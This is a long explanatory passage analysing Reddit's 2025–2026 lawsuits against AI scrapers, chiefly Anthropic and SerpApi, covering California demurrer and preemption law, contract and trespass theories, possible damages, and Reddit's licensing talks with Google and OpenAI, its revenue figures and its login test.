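Companies that want to buy search results from Google have few options. Google's Custom Search interface allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer takes new customers, and is due to close on January 1, 2027. Google offers its interface for searching the full web only to partners. Masnick himself calls some of the scraping companies "fairly sketchy", but their customers often can't buy the same results from Google.

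On August 28, 2026, SerpApi turned part of this objection into antitrust counterclaims under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, and asked for triple damages. The counterclaims concern Reddit's mid-2024 change to its robots.txt file, after which Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant allegedly lost access to new Reddit threads while Google kept it. Mojeek's chief executive described the effect as "killing everything for search but Google". SerpApi also argues that Reddit can't claim it was relying on SearchGuard to protect anyone's copyright during the first six months of this arrangement, because SearchGuard did not yet exist.

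The unequal treatment seems well supported, but it is much less clear whether it broke antitrust law. US companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and SerpApi will have to show that it was harmed as a competitor or customer, not just that small search engines were. The counterclaims were still at an early stage in November. In the latest reported dispute, also that month, Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

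Reddit responds to the open-web objection by saying it supports an open internet but does not accept that outsiders may misuse posts "just because it's public". It says scrapers avoid the conditions its licensees accept and can therefore ignore deletions and users' privacy. SerpApi's own brief supports Reddit's argument, because it lists background checks among the uses of SerpApi's service, and Reddit's policy forbids licensees to use posts for background checks. A person who wrote about an addiction under a pseudonym has good reason to prefer Reddit's rules to SerpApi's.

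However, users would benefit from those rules whether or not Reddit got paid, and Reddit is also asking for lost licence fees. Its users also have no say in which companies may read their posts. Some might be glad for Perplexity to quote and link to their advice, and as the owners of their posts they could permit it, but Reddit could still bring a claim against a scraper that got past SearchGuard to collect it.

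Masnick's prediction that a Reddit victory would close off most of the open internet goes further than the rulings so far support. Judge Stein has held that ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201, so a website can't create this kind of claim just by posting a notice. Engelmayer's reasoning applies to a working technical barrier that protects copyrighted text with some permission from the copyright owners. But many large sites could meet those conditions by adding a bot check and a clause in their terms of use, and an archive that got past the check could then face the same claim as SerpApi. Archives have reason to worry about Reddit in particular because, according to SerpApi's counterclaims, it cut off the Internet Archive in August 2025 despite its 2024 promise to the archive.

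## Back in San Francisco Superior Court, April to December 2026

When the case returned to state court, Anthropic had still not answered Reddit's allegations. In June 2026 it filed a demurrer, a California motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes Anthropic's two grounds, that Reddit was claiming rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those copyright law already protects, and that it "fails to allege facts sufficient for a viable cause of action".

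On a demurrer, the judge assumes that Reddit's factual allegations are true, including that Anthropic's bots visited its site 100,000 times. He does not have to accept Reddit's legal conclusions, such as the claim that those visits created a contract. If he sustains the demurrer, he also decides whether Reddit may rewrite its complaint. If he overrules it, Anthropic must answer the complaint and the case moves towards trial.

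A California judge can't use a demurrer to remove only the weak part of a claim. This helps Reddit, which supports several of its claims with more than one theory.

### Preemption before a state judge

Anthropic's first ground combines two kinds of preemption. "Equivalent to" refers to section 301 of the Copyright Act, which the companies had already argued about in federal court. "In conflict with" refers to conflict preemption, the defence that Bright Data used against X.

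Judge Thompson had rejected the section 301 argument in her remand order. State judges do not have to follow her order or the Ninth Circuit decisions she relied on, but they do have to follow California's appeal courts. In Kabehie v. Zoland (2002), a dispute over recorded music, the California Court of Appeal held that a contract claim does not escape preemption just because it involves a promise, and that the judge has to look at what the defendant promised. A promise to pay for using a recording gives the seller a right that copyright does not. But a promise only not to copy the recording gives the seller no right beyond copyright, so the Copyright Act preempts a claim for breaking it.

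Kabehie helps Anthropic more than the broader Ninth Circuit statement that Reddit had quoted to Thompson. Reddit's User Agreement forbids visitors to scrape posts or exploit them commercially without written consent, which is close to a copyright owner's right to refuse permission. It does not make visitors promise to pay for posts. Reddit's best answer is that the agreement also limits how visitors reach the site and how much they burden it. If either limit supports a valid claim of breach, the whole contract claim survives the demurrer.

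Anthropic can also cite Genius v. Google, which closely resembles Reddit's case. Genius runs a website of song lyrics that other people hold the copyrights to, and its terms forbid visitors to copy them commercially. It suspected that lyrics in Google's search results came from its site, so it varied the style of the apostrophes in some songs to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up on Google. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted Genius's contract claim, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A California judge can disagree with that decision, and Genius had not made promises to songwriters about privacy or deletion like those Reddit made to its users.

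The unjust enrichment claim looks the most vulnerable. Rijo notes that Thompson cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, Best Carpet Values v. Google, for the point that copyright can cover a commercial website. In that case, website owners objected to ads that a Google app displayed over their pages, and the court held that the Copyright Act preempted their unjust enrichment claim. Judge Engelmayer also found Reddit's New York unjust enrichment claim preempted on July 31, 2026, twelve days before the hearing on Anthropic's demurrer.

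### Reddit's opposition and Bartz v. Anthropic

Reddit filed its opposition on July 17. It reportedly cited Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case that Anthropic had partly lost, to argue that a company can have the right to train on a text and still be liable for how it got the text.

Three writers brought that case over books Anthropic had collected to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. On June 23, 2025, less than three weeks after Reddit sued, Judge Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had paid for. But he held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later used some of them for training.

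The pirated copies led to a $1.5 billion settlement, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge approved the settlement and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. The judge approved it in July 2026, the month Reddit filed its opposition.

Bartz makes Reddit's bookshop analogy more persuasive. Anthropic can't defend everything it did with Reddit's posts just by saying training is lawful. But the case is also awkward for Reddit, because downloading the pirated books was itself copyright infringement. Anthropic can reply that copyright law already covers how a company acquires text, so a state-law claim about acquisition is really a copyright claim.

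The facts also differ, because the pirate libraries had no right to offer the books, while Reddit displays its posts free to anyone with a browser. To show that Anthropic did wrong by collecting the posts, Reddit has to prove that the company broke the site's rules for visitors or harmed its servers, and Bartz is little help in proving either.

Alsup also wrote the ruling in X Corp. v. Bright Data that Anthropic relies on for preemption. His rejection of X's claims is consistent with his objection to pirated copies, because the copies infringed the authors' copyrights and X had no copyrights in its users' posts.

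### The hearing before Judge Kahn

Judge Harold E. Kahn heard the demurrer on August 12. The lawyers argued about preemption for nearly two hours, according to the Daily Journal. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) describes "intensive questioning" of Anthropic's case. Anthropic said the lawsuit was really a copyright dispute. Reddit replied that Anthropic had also violated its privacy policies and other obligations on the use of people's data. Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule.

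Kahn's interest in privacy most helps Reddit's claim that Anthropic interfered with its contracts with users. Thompson relied on Reddit's privacy promises to those users in her remand order, and the promises fit the exception that Alsup described in the X case. Privacy is less helpful to the trespass claim, which concerns servers, or to a contract claim seeking lost licence fees. Kahn could accept the privacy argument and still dismiss some claims.

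No ruling on the demurrer appears to have become public by early December 2026. In late September, Rijo still said that Anthropic had not had to answer the allegations on the merits. California judges can't draw their salaries while a matter submitted to them remains undecided for more than 90 days, so if Kahn took the demurrer under submission at the hearing, his decision was due by about November 10. He may have ruled without press coverage or asked for more briefing, which would extend the deadline.

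Kahn's ruling can be appealed, unlike Thompson's remand order. If he ends the case, Reddit can appeal to the California Court of Appeal. If he lets it continue, Anthropic can ask that court to review the ruling before trial, though it seldom agrees to, or raise preemption again after a trial. Because preemption is a question of federal law, the US Supreme Court could eventually review it too. A state appellate decision on AI scraping would have much more influence than Kahn's ruling, which won't bind other courts.

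### The dispute over Anthropic's records

In California, a demurrer does not normally pause discovery, the stage in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. Reddit needs Anthropic's records because it can't tell from its own logs what the crawlers saved or which text Anthropic used to train Claude.

Reddit also needs to know where each post came from, since copies from Pushshift or Common Crawl do little to support its contract and trespass claims. Web archives usually store a page's address and collection date, so an expert with access to the raw files could identify many of these copies. Reddit could also compare the files with its own list of deleted posts. This would be much better evidence of whether Claude had learned from deleted posts than Claude's own statement that it didn't know.

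Anthropic has reportedly objected that Reddit is a competitor in AI. Reddit does not sell a general-purpose model like Claude, but it has an AI search feature, Reddit Answers, and does business with Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main rivals. The mix of text used to train a model, and the way the developer filters it, can be among the developer's most valuable secrets.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the material from Reddit's managers, even if those managers would never build a model. Reddit still wants to sell Anthropic a licence, and its negotiators could ask for a higher price if they knew how many posts Anthropic had used and how highly Anthropic's engineers valued them.

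Courts usually deal with this through a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. Reddit's best argument is that its outside lawyers and hired experts can inspect the data without showing it to anyone at the company. In writers' copyright litigation against OpenAI, for example, the plaintiffs agreed to examine training data on an offline computer in a secure room. This would meet most of Anthropic's objection, but Reddit's in-house lawyers would then have to decide whether to settle without seeing some of the best evidence.

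The court reportedly moved a hearing on the protective order to October 1. The dispute also reportedly includes motions to compel, which ask a judge to order a party to hand over material it has withheld. Neither the outcome nor any trial date appears to be public.

### Whether a crawler accepts Reddit's terms

If the contract claim survives, Reddit will have to prove that Anthropic agreed to the User Agreement even though it never clicked a button to accept it. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows automated programs to form contracts even if nobody reviews their actions, so the absence of a human reader is not a complete defence. But not every request for a web page forms a contract, and Anthropic still needed some notice of Reddit's terms.

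Anthropic's best argument is that a link to the terms on a public page does not give enough notice of them. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), a customer sued the bookseller after it cancelled his online order. The website's terms required arbitration, and a link to them was visible near the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit held that the terms did not bind him because nothing told him that continuing meant agreeing to them. The California Court of Appeal took a similar approach to a flower seller's website two years later. A link gives even less notice when a crawler saves a Reddit thread than when a customer places an order.

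These were consumers, however, while Anthropic is a technology company that knows what a website's terms are. Reddit reportedly pointed out in its opposition that Anthropic's own terms forbid scraping, which makes it harder for Anthropic to say that such a ban surprised it. This does not prove that Anthropic thinks a visitor can accept a ban without an account, since people generally have to sign up and agree to its terms before using Claude.

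Reddit has stronger evidence that Anthropic knew of its terms. It says it warned Anthropic directly, and the block-list statement suggests that Anthropic knew by July 2024 that Reddit objected to being crawled, although Anthropic could have known this without seeing the terms. Employees who opened Reddit accounts would have seen the agreement, but Anthropic can reply that people who join a forum for personal reasons do not accept contracts on their employer's behalf.

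Register.com v. Verio (2004) shows how a court can infer agreement from knowledge of a site's terms. Verio used robots to repeatedly look up the owners of new web addresses in Register.com's database so that it could sell them services. The terms appeared only after each lookup, and Verio argued that it had never accepted them. The federal appeals court in New York compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price sign only after the first bite. The court reasoned that this excuse might work once, but not after many visits. Reddit can make the same argument about any visits Anthropic made after Reddit warned it, though a California judge may decline to follow a New York federal court.

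Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in San Francisco reached different results in two cases about scraping social networks. In one, hiQ Labs had copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs. After LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, hiQ won an order protecting its access. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order twice, the second time in April 2022, reasoning that the federal law against computer hacking probably did not cover pages that anyone could open. Scrapers often cite this part of the case.

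But hiQ lost on contract in November 2022, when Chen ruled that LinkedIn's terms prohibited both hiQ's scraping and the fake accounts its contractors used. hiQ had its own presence on LinkedIn and had accepted those terms, so the ruling does not establish that they bind someone who had not accepted them. Chen also left open for trial the defence that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and done nothing. Anthropic could try a similar defence, because Reddit let people copy its posts in bulk for free until 2023.

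In January 2024, Chen ruled for the scraper in Meta v. Bright Data. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta had no evidence that the company was logged in when it collected the data. Chen interpreted Meta's terms as covering what people did as users of its services, and held that the terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged off. He also rejected Meta's argument that the scraping ban still bound Bright Data after it closed its accounts. Meta dropped the rest of the case a few weeks later.

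Reddit's User Agreement is broader than Meta's terms because it defines using the site as acceptance. Reddit can therefore argue that its agreement covers logged-off visitors, whom Meta's terms left out. This answers Chen's point about wording but not whether those visitors had notice of the terms, because a company can't bind people just by writing that they have agreed.

Together, these cases favor Anthropic on visits before it knew of Reddit's terms and Reddit on visits after a clear warning. If a court divides the timeline this way, Reddit would have a contract only for the period in which it can show the least copying. That contract would cover the 100,000 alleged visits after July 2024 but might not cover most of the text used to train the early versions of Claude.

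### Whether the servers have to suffer

The main obstacle to Reddit's trespass to chattels claim is Intel v. Hamidi. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over about two years. Intel asked him to stop and tried to block the messages, but he got around its filters. Intel complained that the emails distracted its staff. In 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi, four to three, because he had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation.

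Anthropic can argue that Reddit is making the same mistake Intel made in Hamidi. Intel objected to the content of the emails, not to any strain on its machines. Similarly, Reddit objects to Anthropic using its posts to build Claude, and would object just as much if the copying had put no load on its servers. Under Hamidi, that kind of loss may support some other claim, but it isn't trespass.

Reddit's best precedent is eBay v. Bidder's Edge, a federal case from 2000 about a website that collected listings from many auction sites. Bidder's Edge's crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and at one point sent about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. The judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because other companies would probably do the same if he allowed it, and together they could slow or crash eBay's site. In Hamidi, the California Supreme Court treated the decision as a case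 about threatened harm to a computer system, the kind of harm Reddit says it faces from AI crawlers.

The numbers are much less helpful to Reddit. Bidder's Edge made about as many requests in a day as Reddit attributes to Anthropic over several months. If the visits ran from late July to October 2024, they averaged a little over 1,000 a day. Reddit had 73.1 million daily visitors in late 2023, and if each opened only one page, Anthropic's bots would have added about 0.0015% to the traffic, roughly a thousandth of the share in the eBay case.

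The cost to Reddit was probably tiny as well. If every request had returned a megabyte, Anthropic would have taken about 100 gigabytes, which a content delivery network might carry for around $10 at list prices. Reddit would also have spent something on staff and software to detect the bots, but it needs those to deal with scrapers in general.

Kahn could still let this claim proceed, because he has to accept Reddit's allegation that the bots used up server capacity. Reddit could also ask to rewrite the claim with more detail, as X successfully did against Bright Data.

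### What Reddit could recover

The five claims lead to very different sums. Contract damages are meant to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Anthropic could have kept its alleged promise by not scraping Reddit, and Reddit would then have received no licence fee. Anthropic can therefore argue that it owes little more than what Reddit spent serving the pages.

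Reddit answers that Anthropic wanted the text and would have paid for it if it couldn't have taken it. Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI support this argument, because courts distrust hypothetical prices. In Oracle v. SAP, a copyright case between software companies, a jury awarded Oracle $1.3 billion for a licence that SAP had never bought. The trial judge threw the award out as speculative and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2014, partly because Oracle had no history of selling such licences. Reddit has a history of licensing its data, at least from January 2024.

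The result depends heavily on the period. At Google's reported price of $60 million a year, the whole period of alleged scraping, from December 2021 to October 2024, would cost about $170 million. The portion from April 2023, when Reddit announced that AI training required its approval, would cost about $90 million, and the roughly three months after Anthropic's block-list statement would cost about $15 million.

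Even these figures may be too high, since Google also pays for new posts and the right to display them. But the price of an archive does not depend on how long it takes to copy. A company that copied all of Reddit in a weekend would owe almost nothing under a calculation based on time, so Reddit can fairly argue for a fee based on what Anthropic took.

Time limits could reduce some claims further. California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract, three for trespass to chattels and two for interference with a contract. Reddit sued on June 4, 2025, so its interference claim would normally cover only conduct since June 2023, unless Reddit can show that it could not reasonably have discovered earlier conduct sooner. That would be difficult to show for anything disclosed in the research paper Anthropic published in December 2021.

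Recovery for unjust enrichment is based on Anthropic's gain rather than Reddit's loss. If a court decided that Anthropic had acted innocently, it would probably measure that gain by the market price of the posts. If it decided that Anthropic had knowingly done wrong, it could instead award Reddit the profit that came from the posts. Reddit would then have to separate the value of its posts from that of Anthropic's other data, its engineers' work and its computing power.

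An expert might estimate how much Reddit's text contributed by training two otherwise identical small models, one with the text and one without it, and comparing their performance. Other text would probably make up for much of the difference, which favors Anthropic. Even a clear difference would be hard to convert into a dollar amount, especially for years in which Anthropic spent more than it earned.

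The unfair competition claim is unlikely to produce much money. Section 17200 lets a private plaintiff recover money or property that the defendant took from it, but not ordinary damages. In Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin (2003), a company lost a commission because a rival allegedly won a military contract through bribery. The California Supreme Court held that the company could not recover the commission under this law because it had never owned the money. A fee for a licence that Anthropic never signed looks much the same. Reddit could still seek an injunction.

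California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract. To get them, Reddit would have to win on trespass or interference and show by clear and convincing evidence that Anthropic acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Reddit's best evidence is the alleged visits after the block-list statement, if it can show they were deliberate. Visits caused by a forgotten crawler or a badly configured block list would be the result of carelessness, which would not normally justify punitive damages.

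The $1.5 billion Bartz settlement is a poor guide to the value of Reddit's case. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of $72 billion for about 480,000 works. Reddit has no fixed sum to claim for each post. The Bartz plaintiffs also had a ruling that keeping the pirated library was not fair use, while Reddit has not yet won a decision on the merits.

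An injunction could be worth more to Reddit than damages, depending on its terms. LinkedIn's case ended in December 2022 with hiQ agreeing to a judgment for $500,000 that also required it to delete its scraped data and the software built with it. In the Bartz settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files, but not the models it had trained. An order that only kept Anthropic's bots off Reddit would have little effect on the company, since it says it already blocks them. To justify an order covering the models, Reddit would first have to show which of them Anthropic had trained on Reddit users' posts.

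## Renewal talks, licensing revenue and the login test, 2025 to 2026

While its lawsuits moved slowly, Reddit also had to keep its existing customers. The licences it signed in January 2024 had terms of two to three years, so the longest would expire around January 2027. Reddit has not published an end date for its contract with Google or OpenAI.

Talks on a new Google contract started long before then. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) describes them as being at an early stage on September 17, 2025. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* adds that Reddit was talking to OpenAI too. Reddit wanted a variable price and help getting people who read its posts in AI answers to write posts themselves. It also wanted a bigger place in Google's AI products, which The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing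 deal with Google* identifies as the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

Huffman had told investors in July 2025 that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals," according to Sherwood News. In early 2024, nobody knew how often AI systems would look up Reddit threads to answer questions. By mid-2025, Reddit was among the sites that AI answers cited most, and as far as outsiders can tell, it was still charging its 2024 prices.

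### How a price could follow use

Under the plan, according to a description Jaźwińska quotes, Reddit would earn more "as it becomes more vital to AI answers". Reddit has not published a formula, but the simplest would be a fee per answer. If Google paid a tenth of a cent for each AI answer that used a Reddit post, it would take 60 billion such answers a year to reach the $60 million it reportedly pays now. That is about 1.2% of the five trillion searches Google says it handles annually. Payments would rise without renegotiation if Google's AI answered more questions or relied more on Reddit. The contract could also include a guaranteed minimum to protect Reddit from a sudden drop in payments and a cap to protect Google from a sudden rise.

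Google could instead share part of its advertising revenue from AI answers with the websites it cites. Perplexity announced a revenue-sharing fund for publishers in August 2025, two months before Reddit sued it. In September 2025, Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites state their terms in a form crawlers can read, including a price per crawl or per AI answer.

Citations are fairly easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how much a post contributed to an answer. An answer about dishwashers might link to a Reddit thread and four reviews, and the thread might supply the one useful fact or just repeat the reviews. A model may also use something it learned from Reddit posts in training but link to another site, in which case Reddit would earn nothing from a per-citation fee.

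A better test would have the system answer the same questions with and without access to Reddit, and ask people which answers they preferred. Google could do this easily, but Reddit couldn't because it doesn't run Google's systems. But Google would have an incentive to choose questions that other websites answer just as well.

Google also decides which pages its AI retrieves, so it could lower a variable price by citing Reddit less. To detect this, Reddit would need a right to inspect Google's records, and even then it might struggle to tell a cost-cutting decision from an ordinary improvement to search. Reddit currently has good reason to remove posts that marketers plant in order to be quoted, but under variable pricing it would also earn money from them.

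The transcript of Reddit's July 2026 earnings call (Reddit, 2026) suggests a way around some of these problems. Huffman listed separate uses for Reddit's data: training, later training that teaches models how to talk, "grounding" (basing an answer on retrieved text), and use as a search index. A contract could charge a fixed sum for training and a variable fee for retrieval, where Google at least has logs. It is unclear whether Reddit has proposed this.

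### Readers as part of the price

Reddit wants these deals to bring in new users as well as money. Its executives want chatbots that draw on Reddit posts to name Reddit in their answers and send people there, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Some of those people might then write posts that Reddit can license and sell advertising alongside.

A rough calculation shows why Reddit might prefer gaining users to receiving cash. PPC Land reports that Reddit's average revenue per daily user in the US was $11.85 in the second quarter of 2026, or about $47 a year. At that rate, 1.3 million more daily users in the US would bring in about as much as Google's reported annual fee. People arriving from AI answers would probably be worth much less than the average at first. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, said in an interview that logged-in users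 are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

Visits are easier to measure than contributions to an answer, since Reddit can often see where a click came from. But they are harder to obtain, because users may not click a link even if a contract requires Google to show it. Huffman said in October 2025 that chatbots are "not a traffic driver today", according to Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

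### Reddit takes a harder line

On that October 2025 call, Huffman had no licensing news and called Reddit's relationships with its AI partners "healthy and collaborative". He was still friendly on a call in the first half of 2026, describing the Google and OpenAI partnerships as "very meaningful to us" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI. Reddit's shares fell about 9% that Wednesday, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Executives were asking what Reddit gained by supplying Google with posts if AI answers reduced visits to Reddit, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit weighs cutting off Google’s AI access* (2026), a newsletter summary of the Journal's story. USA Today, Politico, Reuters, The Economist and the magazine publisher People Inc. were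 considering similar steps. The only comment from Reddit in EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* was that it would focus on "doing what's best for Reddit".

The reports show that Reddit had discussed leaving, not that it had decided to. A company in a negotiation also benefits if the other side thinks it might leave. On July 30, the analyst Rich Greenfield asked Huffman whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI the following year. Huffman did not rule it out. "I think the range of outcomes is wide," he replied, adding that training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews were all "independent decisions".

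Google's AI summaries and its ordinary search results are difficult to separate in practice. Shopifreaks notes that a publisher that blocks Google's crawler usually disappears from both. Reddit could separate them by contract only if Google agreed. Google said in 2024 that its licence did not change how it used pages its crawler could reach. If the licence lapsed and Reddit still let the crawler in, Google would lose access to the Data API but might keep using the posts. Reddit would then have to accept this, block Google and lose its search visitors, or sue the company that sends it about half its traffic.

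Another analyst asked on the same call when investors could expect a result, and Huffman gave no date. As of the end of October, neither Reddit nor the two buyers had announced whether the 2024 contracts would be renewed or ended. Fischer reported then that Reddit would keep licensing its content.

### The record fall in Reddit's shares

On July 31, the day after the earnings call, Reddit's shares fell 21% to $140.67, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. The Straits Times, in a Bloomberg report, attributes the drop to the lack of new AI licences. Some analysts had hoped for a new deal with Google, and some investors wanted Reddit to rely less on advertising.

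Greenfield gave a different explanation during the call, when the shares were already down sharply. He told Huffman that investors thought Reddit had "a user problem, especially in the U.S.", because AI search would send it fewer visitors. PPC Land also blamed "search fears" in its headline.

The size of the fall suggests that the licence fee accounted for only a small part of it. Reddit had 207 million fully diluted shares, so a drop of about $37 a share erased roughly $7.7 billion in market value, nearly 130 times what Google reportedly pays in a year. Investors may have been counting on a much larger contract, or may have worried that AI answers would take away Reddit's readers faster than AI companies would pay for its posts. Both explanations involve Google, and the share price doesn't show how much each one mattered.

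### What licensing has earned

Reddit does not report licensing revenue separately. Most of it falls under "other revenue", which also includes smaller items such as paid memberships, so the shares below are slightly too high for licensing alone. The figures come from Reddit's quarterly results, rounded to the nearest million dollars.

| Quarter | Total revenue ($ million) | Other revenue ($ million) | Other revenue as share of total |
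|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 243 | 20 | 8.2% |
| Q2 2024 | 281 | 28 | 10.0% |
| Q3 2024 | 348 | 33 | 9.5% |
| Q4 2024 | 428 | 33 | 7.7% |
| Q1 2025 | 392 | 34 | 8.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 500 | 35 | 7.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 585 | 36 | 6.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 726 | 36 | 5.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 663 | 39 | 5.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 805 | 43 | 5.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 895 | 48 | 5.4% |

A Reddit executive said licensing made up about 10% of revenue in 2024. That was right for the middle of the year, but other revenue, which includes licensing, was just under 9% of the full-year total. Other revenue has since grown, but its share has fallen because advertising revenue nearly quadrupled between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026.

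Rijo calculates that Reddit took in about $3.09 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. Google's reported $60 million would be 1.9% of that, compared with 4.6% of revenue in 2024. Advertising revenue rose by $85 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than Google's reported $60 million. Licensing matters more to profit than to sales, but even if all $48 million of other revenue in the third quarter had been profit, it would have equalled 17% of Reddit's $283 million net income.

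Reddit's other revenue barely moved from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. Two large fixed-price contracts would produce that pattern. Sherwood News puts the Google and OpenAI licences at $60 million a year each, or $30 million a quarter together, though some estimates for OpenAI are nearer $70 million a year. If those figures are right, the two companies accounted for nearly all of Reddit's licensing revenue.

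Other revenue then rose by a third in three quarters, from $36 million to $48 million. Over a full year, the extra $12 million a quarter would nearly equal the value of another Google licence, yet Reddit announced no new AI licensee. Huffman told investors in July that more companies wanted the data "for different use cases or at different scales", so smaller buyers may explain the increase. Existing customers may also have paid more, or Reddit may have sold more of the other products it counts as other revenue. Reddit doesn't give the cause in its results.

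### Reddit's dependence on Google

Reddit gets both visitors and licence fees from Google, and the visitors are worth more. Greenfield said in October 2025 that about half of Reddit's traffic came directly and half from Google, and Huffman called those numbers approximate "but pretty close". Reddit became more dependent on Google when it shut out other search engines in 2024, so a rival could hardly replace any visitors lost from Google.

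Someone who searches Google for mattress advice may now read an AI Overview based on a Reddit thread and never open the thread. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, lets them ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

Reddit's search traffic was roughly flat in the third quarter of 2025 but weakened late in the second quarter of 2026. It fell meaningfully in the third quarter, and in October referrals dropped by an average of more than one million a week, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Reddit warned that if this continued, its 130 million daily users could decline by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, a loss of at least 13 million. The decline was largest among logged-out visitors and on the website, but it also affected logged-in users and the app.

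Huffman's leading hypothesis is that Google's AI features are responsible. *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) takes its headline from his remarks on the October call. He also mentioned that Google had lowered the ranking of pages Reddit had translated by machine. Reddit did not say how much either change contributed. However, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Google search to websites overall had been relatively stable over the past year.

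Reddit's user figures fit the AI explanation better than the translation one. Translated pages matter mainly outside the US, but between the second and third quarters of 2026, daily users fell 5% in the US and rose 3% elsewhere. An ordinary change in Google's rankings could also explain the US decline. Reddit benefited from such changes in late 2023, so it can't assume that every later loss is due to AI.

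More than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience comes from logged-in users and the app, according to Huffman. That leaves less than 20%, or at most about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026, for logged-out visitors to the website. Not all of these visitors come from Google, but that maximum is more than eleven times the $15 million a quarter that Google reportedly pays for its licence, and some people who find Reddit through search later join. Reddit would therefore take a considerable risk by blocking Google to get a higher licence fee.

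Leaving Google becomes less risky for Reddit as search visits decline, because it has fewer of them to lose. This may be why Reddit began to discuss leaving in 2026 rather than 2024. But leaving wouldn't necessarily bring the lost visitors back. Google could answer the mattress question from other websites, perhaps less well, and many people would still not click on anything.

### The login test

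On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become mainly a site for people who log in. It planned to start with a test outside the US before the end of the year and use the results to decide on broader changes. Logged-out visitors would still be able to read the homepage and any page they reached through a link from a search engine or a friend. Fischer reports that Reddit had not yet decided what else they could see.

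Reddit expects to earn more from people who log in because it can learn their interests, recommend communities and choose advertisements for them. Wong put their engagement at five times that of logged-out users, but people who already have accounts are probably keener on Reddit than those who don't, so making casual readers create accounts won't turn them into regular users.

If Reddit closed a page to logged-out visitors and lost everyone who refused to sign up, it would break even when one visitor in five signed up, assuming each new member became as valuable as an existing one. If new members were only half as engaged, it would need two in five. The planned exceptions for linked pages would reduce the losses but also give people less reason to join.

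Reddit says it will watch how many visitors sign up. A more useful test would compare advertising revenue and the number of new posts in the test countries with those in similar countries where nothing changed. Success abroad might not carry over to the US, where losing a reader costs Reddit more. It earned $11.85 per daily user there in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $2.26 elsewhere. Outsiders will find the results hard to judge because Reddit stopped publishing separate numbers for logged-in and logged-out users after that quarter.

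The second aim is to keep scrapers out. Reddit says that most unauthorised scraping takes place on the open web, outside the logged-in part of the site. This is to be expected while most of Reddit is open, and it doesn't prove that requiring a login would stop scrapers. They could create accounts, though Reddit could then limit or close those accounts. They could also follow large numbers of links to pages that remain public, or take snippets from Google without visiting Reddit, as SerpApi allegedly did.

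A login requirement could strengthen Reddit's position in court. A company that had created an account would find it harder than Anthropic does to deny accepting the User Agreement. A login wall would also be Reddit's own barrier, unlike Google's SearchGuard, and SerpApi's argument that anyone can see the pages would not apply to pages behind it. These advantages are an inference from the earlier rulings, and would apply only to future scraping, not to the visits Reddit is already suing over.

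Readers would lose some privacy under the new system. A person can now read about a chronic illness on Reddit without an account, but after the change Reddit could connect more of that reading with a profile. Reddit says it won't require real names, and logged-in users will be able to opt out of personalisation. It is also relaunching an incognito mode in the app, which lets people read, but not comment, without affecting their accounts. These measures don't help people who don't want an account.

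Reddit has long presented itself as a supporter of the open web, and Huffman said he had personally resisted requiring logins for that reason. He told Axios that personalisation had become more important and protecting the content from scrapers more urgent. Most other large consumer platforms already require people to log in, but Reddit has more to lose because so many people find it by searching for advice rather than opening an app.

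### Whether suing has brought in licensees

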